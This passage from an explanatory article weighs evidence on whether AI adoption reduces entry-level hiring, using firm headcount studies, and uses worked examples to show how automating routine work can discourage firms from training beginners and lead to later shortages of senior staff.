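Kharazian and colleagues found that entry-level headcount rose by 12% after AI adoption at the Ramp customers that spend the most on AI per employee. Those firms tend to be small, whereas the average firm in the programming study has about 8,300 employees and the ADP data contain few very small firms. Entry-level employment could be falling at large employers while rising at small ones.

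The 12% rise in entry-level headcount is also weak evidence of what AI does to beginners' work, because total headcount rose by almost as much (10.2%) and a fast-growing firm needs more people at every level. If 30% of a firm's staff were entry-level before adoption, these rates would raise that share to only 30.5%.

Measuring headcount instead of hiring can even reverse the result. Raymond and Dillon compared firms that bought Copilot with firms that never did, before and after late 2022, without using the contract reviews. Adopters' technical hiring fell by 10% while their technical headcount rose by 7%. Neither number measures the effect of AI, because the adopters had hired heavily in 2021, which left them with more staff and made their later hiring look low. A similar hiring boom before adoption could inflate the Ramp figures, so the contract-review results are better evidence, at least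 for large firms.

### The cost of not training beginners

Bloomberg's *Is AI Killing Entry-Level Jobs?* (2025) points out that some routine jobs are stepping stones to a career. The routine work also helps pay for the training. Suppose a new agent at the furniture shop costs $50,000 a year in pay and supervision. For two years the agent mostly answers parcel questions, work worth $45,000 a year, so the training costs the shop a net $10,000. Once trained, the agent can settle disputes and is worth $30,000 more than their pay to whoever employs them. If half the trained agents leave for other employers, the shop can expect to get back $15,000 per agent, which is more than the training cost, so hiring a beginner is worthwhile.

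A chatbot then takes over the parcel questions, and the beginner's remaining work is worth only $40,000 a year. Training a beginner now costs the shop $20,000. That training would bring employers as a group $30,000, but the shop can expect to get only half of that, so it stops hiring beginners. If every shop does the same, they will all eventually run short of agents who can settle disputes.

Beginners could cover some of the cost by accepting lower pay. In this example, the shop would break even if pay were $2,500 a year lower. So far this doesn't seem to be happening, since the ADP data show no clear link between exposure to AI and young workers' starting pay.

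AI could also make training cheaper. When technical faults shut down the assistant in the customer-service study, agents who had used it still solved problems faster than before they had it, so they had learned from it. If AI cut the new agent's training from two years to one, the cost would fall back to $10,000 and the shop would hire beginners again. But the assistant may depend on experienced people. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond warn that if the best agents contribute fewer solutions of their own, later versions may be worse at new problems.

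A shortage of experienced workers would take years to appear. Suppose a software company loses ten senior programmers a year and replaces them by promoting juniors it hired five years earlier. If it cut junior hiring by 40% in 2023, it would still have ten people to promote each year until 2028, when the number would drop to six. It could try to hire seniors from other firms, but that wouldn't help if those firms had made the same cut.

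The company may be counting on AI to do senior programmers' work by then. Raymond and Dillon think newer agents could replace more experienced people too, though their own data end in June 2025 and cover a tool that mostly suggested code and answered questions. If that happens, the company won't need the missing senior programmers. Otherwise, if it returns to its old level of junior hiring in 2028, it will have too few people to promote until 2033.
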